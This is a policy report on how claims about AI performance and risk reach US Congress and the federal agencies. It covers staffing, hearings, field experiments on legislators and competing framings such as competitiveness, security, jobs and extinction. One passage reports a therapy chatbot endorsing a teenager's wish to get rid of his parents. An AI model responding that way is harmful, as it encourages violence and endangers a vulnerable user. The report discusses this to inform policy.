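# Communicating the Accuracy and Risks of AI to US Federal Policymakers

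## Who in Washington has to understand a claim about AI, and how does it reach them?

Congress, the White House and the federal agencies make US policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and few of the people who work there are AI specialists. They depend on others, such as company lobbyists, academics, think tanks, advocacy groups and civil servants, to tell them how well an AI system performs, what the next one may be able to do, and how likely serious harm is. "Policymaker" here means members of Congress, the staffers who meet outsiders and advise the members, and officials in the White House and the agencies.

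Legislation on AI can be demanding to read. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The draft is nearly 270 pages long, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, told Transformer that people on Capitol Hill increasingly come to him knowing little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

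### Inside a congressional office

Each representative and senator hires a personal staff and organises it as they like, so job titles are only a rough guide to who does what. *Congressional Staff* (2025), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research arm, the Congressional Research Service, describes the roles based on 1,377 job advertisements. The chief of staff is the member's most senior aide, runs the office and advises on strategy and policy decisions. The legislative director leads the policy staff. House directors brief the member on all policy matters, while Senate directors oversee the recommendations on how to vote. Legislative assistants rank below the director. They draft bills and amendments, write memos and talking points, and meet advocacy groups.

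An outsider with a claim to make about AI will often meet a legislative assistant first. The assistant then retells the claim, in a memo or a hallway conversation, to people who never heard the original.

AI is rarely a congressional staffer's only subject. Advertisements for legislative assistants listed between one and nine issues per job and mentioned at most two years of relevant Capitol Hill experience. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for a training course at Stanford University, includes biographies of 24 staffers. One House adviser leads on AI, energy, environment, agriculture, transportation and infrastructure. A Senate legislative assistant supports her senator's AI work while covering space and science, banking, public safety, homeland security, immigration and appropriations. These staffers flew to California for three days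 of lessons on AI, so they probably spend more time on it than most of their colleagues do.

Members of Congress have small personal staffs. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) reports an average of 15 staffers per House office, about eight of them in Washington and the rest in the member's district. The eight include scheduling and press staff. Senators have more help, and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) reports 2,507 Washington staff in their personal offices, or about 25 per senator. Both counts come from telephone directories and are now a few years old, though the House average has hardly changed since 2013.

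Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and other messages a year, according to *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (Noveck, 2025), written testimony to a House subcommittee by New Jersey's chief AI strategist. That averages roughly 400 messages a day for each of the 535 members.

### Committees and their chairs

A member's personal office seldom decides a bill's fate. A new bill goes to a committee, whose chair comes from the majority party and largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a committee vote. Most bills get neither. A bill that wins the vote still needs time on the House or Senate floor, and party leaders control that time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

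Committees employ separate staff for each party, and these staff are important to how a technical claim is received, despite their small number. In interviews and a survey for the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, current and former staffers and the outsiders who deal with them said that committee staff evaluate technical information, provide connections to outside experts and make decisions on legislation. The House had 1,170 committee staff in 2023, 38 percent fewer than in 1977. Its Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles health care, energy and telecommunications as well as AI, had 88.

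DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, names that committee as the one with jurisdiction over various AI matters. But the House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, which held its own hearing, *AI at a Crossroads*, on national versus Californian rules in September 2025. The House Science Committee deals with research. Obernolte's senior legislative assistant for AI also works with staff of the Senate Commerce and Judiciary committees, according to his biography in the Stanford programme. Congress divides its work by subject, and a single AI bill can involve several subjects. A bill on chatbots and children, for example, can raise questions of consumer protection, liability in court and research funding. In the House such a bill can go to several committees, and each can slow it down. Someone who has spent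 months explaining a test result to one committee's staff may have to start again with another's.

Some senators want to fix this. In September, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper proposed a similar panel, which would work alongside the existing committees, in a letter published on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, responded with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, so they will take over the committee chairs in January whether or not any of these proposals is adopted.

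### How claims get into Congress

Claims about AI routinely reach Congress through staff meetings, and more visibly through hearings. The committee invites witnesses, who submit written testimony, speak for about five minutes each and then take questions. Written testimony can include far more than the spoken part. Noveck used hers to give precedents from Brazil, Germany and Iceland and to propose pilots for two numbered recommendations already before the subcommittee. Experts who are not witnesses can still supply questions. Noveck describes how the Federation of American Scientists recruited more than 600 volunteer scientists, who contributed questions and information to more than 40 hearings.

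Companies give many closed briefings, which leave no public transcript, so outside experts have little chance to correct mistakes. Transformer argues that company-sponsored briefings fill a gap that independent technical knowledge should fill, and that their messages inevitably suit the company. It reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million combined.

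Training courses offer more time. Staffers at Stanford's boot camp, held from 10 to 12 August 2026, had 15 sessions, most of them an hour long, on topics including data, chips, health care, robotics, schools, energy, law and AI agents. The sessions on "Mitigating Risk" and governance lasted an hour each, and national security got an hour and a half. The dinner speakers included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Stanford hosts' welcome note said that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research. That is a reasonable view, but universities also have an interest in Congress funding such research.

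Congress has its own advisers. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members and committees, and the Belfer Center's interviewees said its staff compile existing research quickly and effectively. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. The team took on work once done by the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the newer team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

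Congressional staff were short of expert help well before chatbots. Kornberg and Kinsella's *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important and 24 percent were very satisfied with their access. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff to use AI, told House appropriators in March that staffers at every session say they feel behind, and that the House's AI Center of Excellence has operated without dedicated staff or money. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the acting Librarian of Congress asked the same month for $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly for the Congressional Research Service.

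Fellowships bring experts into policymakers' offices. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and the agencies, and TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, though some critics object to such programmes' industry links. A fellowship can lead to a staff job. The legislative assistant who leads on AI for Representative Bob Latta was previously an AI policy fellow with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Staffers also learn from one another. One aide at the Senate Republican Policy Committee covers AI and writes a weekly update for other Senate staff, so a claim in that update reaches many offices without a meeting.

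### The White House and the agencies

A president can act on AI by executive order without waiting for Congress, and Donald Trump signed an order on AI safety days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill. The White House also affects which bills seem worth pursuing. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on technical subjects.

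The Commerce Department has much of the government's civilian expertise on AI. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical guidance, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests AI models. According to Hujber's summary, the Obernolte–Trahan draft bill would give CAISI a basis in law and have it write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress. CAISI's staff can check a claim about a model by testing the model, which hardly anyone in a congressional office can do. This is one reason agency officials pass on claims about AI as well as receive them. The Belfer Center found that congressional staff often consult agency officials before drafting a bill.

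Agencies also seek the public's views through requests for comment, in which an agency publishes a set of questions and a deadline, and anyone may reply in writing. Obernolte and Trahan did something similar when they released their text as a discussion draft to collect reactions from experts and the public before introducing it, according to the press release *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) from Representative Obernolte's office. The usual problem is the volume of replies. Noveck recalls a presidential transition team that invited ideas from the public, received 44,000 and had no way to find the good ones. She had better results at the Patent Office, where examiners asked outsiders one narrow question, whether they knew of earlier inventions relevant to an application.

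Only people with a security clearance may attend classified briefings, which cover matters such as intelligence on foreign AI programmes or what a model can contribute to a cyberattack. Some advertisements for military legislative assistants ask for an active Top Secret clearance, but those for ordinary legislative assistants generally do not, so the person who handles AI in an office may be unable to hear the most alarming claims about it. Those who do hear these claims cannot ask an outside expert about them.

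### What a claim carries with it, and what can come of it

Four things about a claim can vary while the facts stay the same. *Framing* is the choice of which aspect of AI to put first, such as security, jobs, children or extinction. The *messenger* is the person or organisation that delivers the claim, along with their interests and reputation. *Evidence* is whatever the messenger offers in support, such as a test result, an incident, a demonstration or an expert's judgement. The *request* is the specific action the messenger wants the policymaker to take.

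Hickenlooper's letter has all four. He writes as a senator to two colleagues competing to lead his party, so he is a messenger with leverage. He puts young people's first jobs, families' energy bills and farmers' water ahead of catastrophe. He asks for a "day-one plan" that includes outside evaluation of AI systems, and for his party to consider a select committee. His only evidence on catastrophic risk is one sentence saying that AI experts warn of a growing short-term danger. He names no expert and gives no probability. The sentence is presumably based on particular experts' estimates, but readers can't tell from the letter who those experts are or how far they disagree.

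Success with a policymaker can mean four different things too:

- *Attention*: the policymaker takes the meeting, asks a question or holds a hearing.
- *Understanding*: the policymaker could restate the claim correctly, including how uncertain it is.
- *A public position*: the policymaker goes on record with a speech, a letter or a bill.
- *Action*: the government does something, such as passing a law, issuing an order or a rule, or funding a testing programme. A committee's approval of a bill is a step towards action, but it binds nobody.

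Members of Congress can pay attention to AI without understanding it, and can take a public position on it without securing a vote. *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (Bloomberg Government, 2023) quotes two senators after a May 2023 hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Senator Josh Hawley said that guardrails were a good idea, then added, "But what does that mean? I don't know." Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, acknowledged that Congress lacked the expertise. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the same two senators had a joint AI bill and were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on it.

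### Two senses of "accuracy"

In discussions of AI, "accuracy" usually means how often a system gets the right answer on a defined task. It can also mean how faithfully a speaker reports what is known, including the doubts. Either kind of accuracy can exist without the other. For example, a salesman can mislead a staffer about a system that works well.

A speaker can make an inaccurate claim in good faith, and even with a number that is correct for part of what it describes. Noveck told the House subcommittee that committee staff are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980. The directory counts support that figure for the House, where committee staff fell from 1,991 to 1,170. Senate committee staff fell only 9 percent, from 1,307 to 1,194, and the combined drop was about 28 percent. Unless her source counted differently, her figure was right for the House but too high for Congress as a whole,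 which is what she was describing. A legislative assistant with nine issues to cover would have had no reason to check it.

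## What do experiments on lawmakers show about stories, facts and expert advice?

Most advice on how to talk to busy lawmakers comes from people describing what worked for them, but they can't know what would have happened if they had tried something else. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives which message, so a later difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance, not from who was already interested. Political scientists have run such experiments on American officials for years, including a large one about AI. They have often studied state and local government, where there are thousands of officials.

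### Getting an office to click

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories draw lawmakers to a technical subject as effectively as expert information does. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the country. Each office received one of six versions at random. Two versions told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two (the control) gave only background on the think tank. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and geopolitical competition and the other stressed AI's social and ethical effects. One story was about growing competition between the US and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

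The emails also invited legislators to a webinar, which Schiff and Schiff hosted that December. An office counted as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Engagement was 34 percent higher with a story and 28 percent higher with expert information than with the control email. The ethical framing drew as much engagement as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

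These are relative increases, so they can sound bigger than they are. A 34 percent increase over the control group would raise engagement from 3 in every 100 offices to about 4, or from 30 to about 40. The lower baseline seems more likely for an unsolicited email, and the difference matters to an advocate deciding whether to spend a week polishing a story.

Schiff and Schiff describe stories and expert information as equally effective, and rough arithmetic suggests that the gap between the 34 and 28 percent increases in engagement is no reason to prefer stories. Suppose about 2,400 offices received each kind of email and 10 percent of the control group engaged. Then 13.4 percent would have engaged with a story and 12.8 percent with expert information. This difference of 0.6 percentage points is smaller than the difference of about one point that chance alone would typically produce.

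Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged much more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The experiment could not assign these characteristics at random, so other differences between the states may explain the results. The first pattern is still a problem for anyone who hopes to inform the legislatures that know least, because they often have few staff to read the email.

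*Which information do politicians pay attention to?* used a similar method on election candidates. About four weeks before an election, the researchers emailed candidates and offered them a report on climate change or public schools. Each email highlighted one of four kinds of information, and the researchers tracked who clicked. The textbook site PoliSciData summarizes what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that statistics and public opinion drew more clicks than news coverage or the attention of rival parties. None of the four was a personal story, so the result doesn't contradict the Schiffs', but it is evidence against the idea that numbers put politicians off. The approaching election may partly explain the interest in public opinion. In a field experiment reported in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state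 legislators did not care to learn what the public thought.

Clicks measure only attention. An intern can click on a link without the member ever hearing of it. Clicks also don't reveal whether someone who read about Williams's arrest concluded that facial recognition is usually wrong, or that it is occasionally wrong and police should check its results.

### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured an outcome closer to a decision. He worked as an unpaid intern for the bipartisan veterans' caucus in an unnamed Southern state's legislature. In 2015 he prepared briefings on 16 veterans' bills and randomly selected four for each of 76 legislators. He met the legislators one at a time, gave them a one-page research report on each of their four bills, and explained the problem it addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law.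 He left out what party leaders and interest groups wanted. All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting, which few outsiders with a view on AI could expect.

Legislators cosponsored a bill, or publicly signed on as supporters, 8.1 percent of the time without a briefing and 13.5 percent of the time with one. That is a relative increase of more than 60 percent, but only 5.4 percentage points, or about 16 extra signatures from 304 bill briefings. Zelizer called the effect "relatively modest" in the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) and put it at one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed.

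The increase was 5.8 points for bills that reached the House floor and 5.2 for the rest, which suggests he did more than remind people that the bills existed. Everyone hears about bills that reach the floor, so a reminder alone should have had no effect on those.

One bill had a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. Of the legislators who were not briefed on the bill, 93 percent voted for it. Support was about 17 points lower among those who were briefed, even though the sponsor had removed the error before the vote. This is encouraging for anyone who wants lawmakers to weigh evidence against a proposal as well as for it, but the result rests on about 20 briefed legislators and a single bill, which Zelizer warns he singled out after the fact.

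The briefings mainly moved legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer estimated that inclination from how often each legislator had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average level of similarity to the sponsor, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 percent. At low levels of similarity, it made little difference. The same neutral facts therefore widened the gap between likely supporters and likely opponents. An advocate who briefs every office on an AI bill could similarly gain supporters among the sympathetic but hardly any among the doubters.

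Group discussion had a different effect in another of Zelizer's experiments, in which members of a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators drew bills at random to discuss at their meetings. Discussing a bill raised support for it, most of all among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. Zelizer suggests that legislators are usually less supportive of a bill from the other party because they are less sure what is in it, and that discussion removes much of this doubt. He is not certain of this explanation. Attending a discussion with colleagues is also a bigger commitment than accepting a page of notes.

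Information also spread between legislators. Many members of this legislature shared an office suite, so Zelizer could see whether briefing one of them changed what the other did. His dissertation put the effect on the officemate at nearly 80 percent of the effect on the legislator who was briefed, while on the Niskanen Center podcast he said it was about 60 percent. He attributes it partly to the assistants, who sat in a common room and talked all day.

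There is comparable evidence from Congress, though not from an experiment. Christian Fong, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied members who joined a committee partway through a session, often because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had been cosponsoring the new committee member's bills began to vote with that member about four more times a session on the committee's subjects. They already voted together 73 percent of the time, so four votes is a fair share of the remaining disagreement. This suggests that persuading one well-regarded committee member of a claim about AI may achieve more than meeting each of that member's cosponsors.

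None of this made the bills law, and only six of Zelizer's 16 bills reached the House floor. One of the other ten would have stopped trainee military officers from losing a state scholarship early because of their extra classes. It was easy to explain and appealing, but it would have cost the state at least $200,000 a year.

Who gives the briefing also matters. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four field experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did. Zelizer's results therefore probably overstate what an AI company or a campaign group could achieve with the same page of facts.

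### Expert findings that suit the other party

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed 690 local and state officials, including legislative staffers, about subjects more contentious than veterans' bills: needle exchanges for drug users, the safety of genetically modified food, and rent control. Everyone read a short description of a dispute. Some, chosen at random, also read one sentence saying that experts at several universities had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that the food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing. Republicans tended to start out further from the experts' view on needle exchanges, and Democrats on rent control.

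Lee scored officials' policy preferences from 0 to 1, with 1 closest to the expert finding. The extra sentence shifted the scores by 0.09 on rent control and 0.08 on modified food, or about half a step on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The shift on needle exchanges was 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Officials also raised their estimates of how many experts held the view, by 0.08 to 0.14 on a similar scale. Leaving out the staffers made little difference to the results on policy preferences.

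Lee then showed the expert finding to the officials who had not seen it and asked them again. Gaines writes in *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians?*, a summary for the American Political Science Association, that those who had agreed least with the experts changed their preferences most. If officials simply rejected unwelcome facts, one would expect the opposite, although those who already agreed had less room to change.

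The effect still differed by party. When Lee classed the rent control answers as consistent or inconsistent with the expert finding, the sentence moved about 21 percent of Republicans and about 5 percent of Democrats to the experts' side. He concludes that officials care about being accurate, but that his comparison of the parties cannot rule out that partisan bias also played a part.

Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's code in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and got nearly identical results. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but they did not question any new officials.

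*Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, published by Good Authority in autumn 2025, describes an online experiment that Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University and three colleagues ran with 232 elected local officials, including mayors, council members and school board members. Each official saw evidence on two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws and focused deterrence, a method of reducing crime. The evidence was all real, and was either strong (several studies with large samples) or weak (one small study or an anecdote). Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

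This result may be compatible with the Schiffs' finding that stories do as well as expert information, because the Schiffs counted clicks, while Bergan and his colleagues asked officials whether they supported a policy. A story may be as good as a study at getting an official to look but much worse at changing the official's position. Nobody has tested this on the same officials with the same subject.

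The two survey experiments disagree about rent control in a more troubling way. Lee showed officials what economists had concluded, and support for rent control fell. Bergan's team showed officials research the team considered strong, and support rose by more than a point. Both may have reported their evidence correctly, because a policy can help existing tenants without adding homes. If so, officials followed whichever good research they were shown, and their respect for evidence gives them little protection against a speaker who presents it selectively. A speaker on AI could do this, because the same model can have excellent results on one test and an alarming failure rate on another.

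Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, surveyed officials and their voters and found that officials were consistently better informed but no less divided by party over the facts.

A survey answer also has no consequences for the official who gives it. Officials answer right after seeing the evidence, without pressure from party leaders or donors. When a member of Congress who has read a good study comes to vote, time has passed since they read it, and they face pressure from both.

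### Congress, five years later

Zelizer was offering information to legislators who had very little of it, and nobody was arguing the opposite case. The legislators were part-time, with short sessions and little staff support. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The state had also abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs, after which the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 percent to 4.7 percent. Other changes at the same time may explain part of that fall.

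Many people in Washington offer information about AI. A briefing might be a legislator's only source on a veterans' bill, but a briefing on AI might be one of several that week, and the next may contradict it. Zelizer doubted that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a prominent issue such as Obamacare. He spoke directly to the legislators he studied, while members of Congress often hear claims second-hand from their staff.

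There are some reasons to expect the opposite. The Schiffs found more engagement in legislatures with more staff and resources, and Congress has more of both than the typical state legislature. Much of what Congress votes on is also obscure and technical. A narrow provision on how an agency should test models might be more like Zelizer's scholarship bill than Obamacare, at least until a party or a large company takes a side.

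The date of the AI experiment is a bigger problem. The Schiffs sent their emails about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many state legislators had probably never knowingly used a system like it, so an introduction to AI had some novelty. Offices in states without an AI law were more responsive, which suggests that the novelty helped, but it has since worn off. A staffer who uses a chatbot every day may want an answer to a specific question more than a story about why AI matters.

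Party lines may also have shifted. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of AI debates in state legislatures, starts from the observation that early AI policymaking in the US looked bipartisan but later developments have put that in doubt. An ethical framing that appealed equally to both parties in 2021 might now lead lawmakers to associate its sender with one party.

*The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) cites earlier work in which legislators largely could not tell machine-written messages from human ones. Anyone can now use AI to write a fluent email with a moving story and a fact sheet in seconds. Offices that know this may trust all such emails less, including the honest ones.

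### What a federal experiment would have to measure

Researchers can run experiments on Congress. *Do elected officials serve the poor on health care?* (Hayes and Bishin, 2020) reports a field experiment on how members of Congress and state legislators treat poor constituents.

The main difficulty with testing AI briefings in Congress is that Congress is small. Suppose researchers briefed half of the 535 offices on one AI proposal, and the briefing worked as well as Zelizer's, raising support from 8.1 to 13.5 percent. They would have only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result. Zelizer avoided this problem by using 16 bills, so that each legislator supplied 16 observations. But AI bills overlap more than his did. A staffer briefed for one bill on how the government tests models will remember it when the next bill arrives, which makes it harder to compare bills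 with and without a briefing.

Staffers also talk to each other and move between offices. If a briefed office passes the information to an unbriefed one, the two groups look more alike and the briefing seems less effective than it was. The researchers would need to record which offices work together and, ideally, assign each cluster of offices to the same group.

Researchers should measure understanding separately from support. Lee came closest, by asking officials what share of experts held a view. A few weeks after a briefing on AI, a researcher could ask the staffer to explain one of its claims to a colleague who wasn't there. The researcher could then check whether the explanation included the correct number, what it measured, and the original doubts. Some briefings should criticise a weak proposal or correct an exaggerated claim, as Zelizer's did by accident. Otherwise researchers couldn't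 tell whether briefings made offices better at judging what they heard or just more likely to agree with it.

Positions are easier to track, because cosponsorships, hearing questions and votes are public. The researchers would have to follow them for months and decide in advance which ones to count. Government action is much harder to study, because Congress either passes a bill or doesn't, and there is no second Congress for comparison. Zelizer's discussion experiment partly solves this problem, because he randomised bills instead of legislators and could then compare how far the bills got. To do the same with AI, a researcher would need dozens of similar bills and a caucus willing to discuss a random selection of them.

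Such an experiment may be difficult to run. Zelizer had the approval of legislative leaders and kept to subjects with broad support in both parties, partly to avoid influencing contested policy. An experiment on AI risk could not easily avoid doing so, and researchers who believed a warning was urgent might be unwilling to withhold it from half of Congress.

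## Which ways of framing AI risk have reached Congress and the agencies?

In Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, state legislative offices responded as readily to emails about AI ethics as to emails about economic competition. Federal officials have also talked about both. But a framing can suggest a remedy as well as attract attention, and in Washington the economic framing led to specific proposals far more often than the ethical one.

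### Ethics in the introduction, innovation in the plan

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents that the federal government listed as key to its AI strategy. They date from 2016 to 2020, run to about 2,300 pages and come mostly from the White House and the agencies. Schiff looked for three framings: innovation, ethics and geopolitics. Innovation appeared in 59 documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. But innovation was the most frequent framing in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four.

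The ethical language appeared mostly in introductions and mission statements, and less often where officials discussed what the government should do. More than half of the solutions they proposed were cooperation (mostly with industry), research and adoption, access to data, or training for skilled workers. Officials often valued ethics as a way to get people to use AI. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption". Officials rarely mentioned scandals such as wrongful arrests, or Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI.

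Schiff suggests that some ethical proposals, such as tackling structural inequality, went further than officials would accept, while others lacked a workable method. In 2019 the Commerce Department and NIST reported broad agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical concerns, but said it was unclear how to do this. Advocates can more easily help develop a method than change officials' values. Schiff did all the coding himself, so another coder's counts might differ somewhat, but probably not enough to close a gap of 40 to 12.

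Members of Congress changed how they talked about AI in the same period. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined 1,477 tweets about AI that members sent from 2017 to 2019. The share that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, overtaking the share that mentioned innovation. The share that mentioned international competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter.

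Schiff then compared these with 4.9 million tweets from the public. In weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about AI, members tweeted about it 22 percent more than usual. The increase was 20 percent for innovation and 13 percent for ethics, though the ethics result could be due to chance. Schiff infers that policymakers may listen to the public only on the economic side of AI. The data are too sparse to support that inference, because all of Congress sent about two tweets a week on AI ethics and even a real effect would have been hard to detect.

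### Economic competitiveness

Competitiveness is still an easy framing for policymakers to adopt because it presents AI as something the country needs more of. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*, Babin told the House Science Committee in January 2026 that American leadership in AI would strengthen the economy, national security and liberty. He wanted legislation on computing resources, research, workforce training, technical standards and independent evaluations (structured tests of what AI models can do or tend to do). In a hearing transcribed in Rev's *Senate Commerce Hearing on AI Strategy*, a senator from North Carolina asked for faster permits, more energy and exports of American AI to allies.

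Babin's list shows that a request for testing can fit this framing, but a request for limits fits less well because the framing tends to present harms as obstacles to adoption. The framing also supports arguments against regulation. In 2025 the R Street Institute, a think tank, urged Congress to protect a national AI market with a "learning period moratorium" on state regulation. This would be a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

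### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The national security framing is about what someone could do with a capable model, such as break into a bank or design a pathogen. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official from the advocacy group AI Policy Network, gave a stark version at a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He warned that AI "in the wrong hands" could destroy electric grids, create "incurable super viruses" and empty every bank account in the world (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He offered no evidence for these examples in his opening remarks.

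Policymakers already use classified testing, export controls and restricted access to manage dangerous technology, so they can act on this framing by extending familiar work. It also gives them an enemy to act against, but that focus is a weakness for anyone worried about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Keeping a model away from terrorists doesn't help if it misbehaves while its own developers are running it.

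### Children, consumers and jobs

When the risk is harm to children, policymakers can identify a victim and a product. At the same hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's top Democrat, displayed a conversation in which a teenager told a therapy chatbot that he needed to get rid of his parents so that he and the chatbot could be together. The chatbot replied that this sounded perfect. Krishnamoorthi praised Illinois legislators for passing a bill to ban therapy chatbots.

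Both parties have used this framing. In 2024 Lawfare pointed to Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal's work with Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn on children's online safety, and to a similar partnership between Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley on antitrust. The remedies usually apply to products people can already use. A ban on therapy chatbots, for example, does not address a more dangerous model that a company is still training.

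Jobs affect far more voters. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parties in 33 parliaments approach AI and work, describes an October 2025 report from Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, more than half the country's total. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. The moratorium might slow AI down, but it would not retrain or compensate people who lost their jobs.

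Politics may explain the choice of remedy. An adviser to a House progressive said in Axios' *AI+ Government* that many congressional Democrats see AI and affordability as winning issues, and pointed to Sanders's proposal. Republicans have had to discuss jobs too. Nimitz Tech's newsletter summary, *Hearing 9-17-25 House Oversight* (2025), reports that job losses came up repeatedly at a subcommittee hearing in the Republican-controlled House. The jobs framing leaves out harms outside the labour market, including most of what people mean by AI safety.

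### Extinction reaches the Senate

Few federal officials had to consider human extinction from AI in the years Schiff studied. But on 6 December 2023, senators led by Chuck Schumer held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend them to have. The invited experts disagreed widely, as two of the written statements show.

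Bourgon (2023) wrote as chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He argued that developers would probably soon build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. In his view, developers "grow" these systems through training without understanding why the systems behave as they do, and less intelligent beings have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He concluded that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built such AI before solving alignment, but said that AI systems at the time posed no existential threat.

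Bourgon's requests were specific, unlike much of the ethical language in Schiff's documents. He wanted a federal office that could license frontier AI development, mandatory evaluations for dangerous capabilities, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. A senator could have turned several of these into a bill but would have had difficulty checking the claim behind them, that humanity was "nowhere near" solving alignment. Bourgon presented this as MIRI's assessment and did not say how many experts disagreed.

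Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, objected to doomsday language about AI. She argued that the phrase "God-like AI", from an article by the investor Ian Hogarth, was emotive and misleading. She compared fears about AI to earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

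One false alarm about a particle accelerator is weak evidence about AI, and Omaar did not claim otherwise. She wrote that policymakers could not know which experts were right and would have to contend with the risks. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would watch for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. The institute would define AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a response.

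Bourgon and Omaar both wanted someone to be able to recognise when AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. Bourgon wanted a government office with the power to stop development at that point, while Omaar's institute would warn of the danger.

### The China hearing, and what the race framing costs

The House hearing of 25 June 2025, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", was about rivalry with China. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, described a new Cold War and promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to verify their location. The China framing makes it urgent to know which country is ahead, and points towards export controls, security against theft, energy and military adoption.

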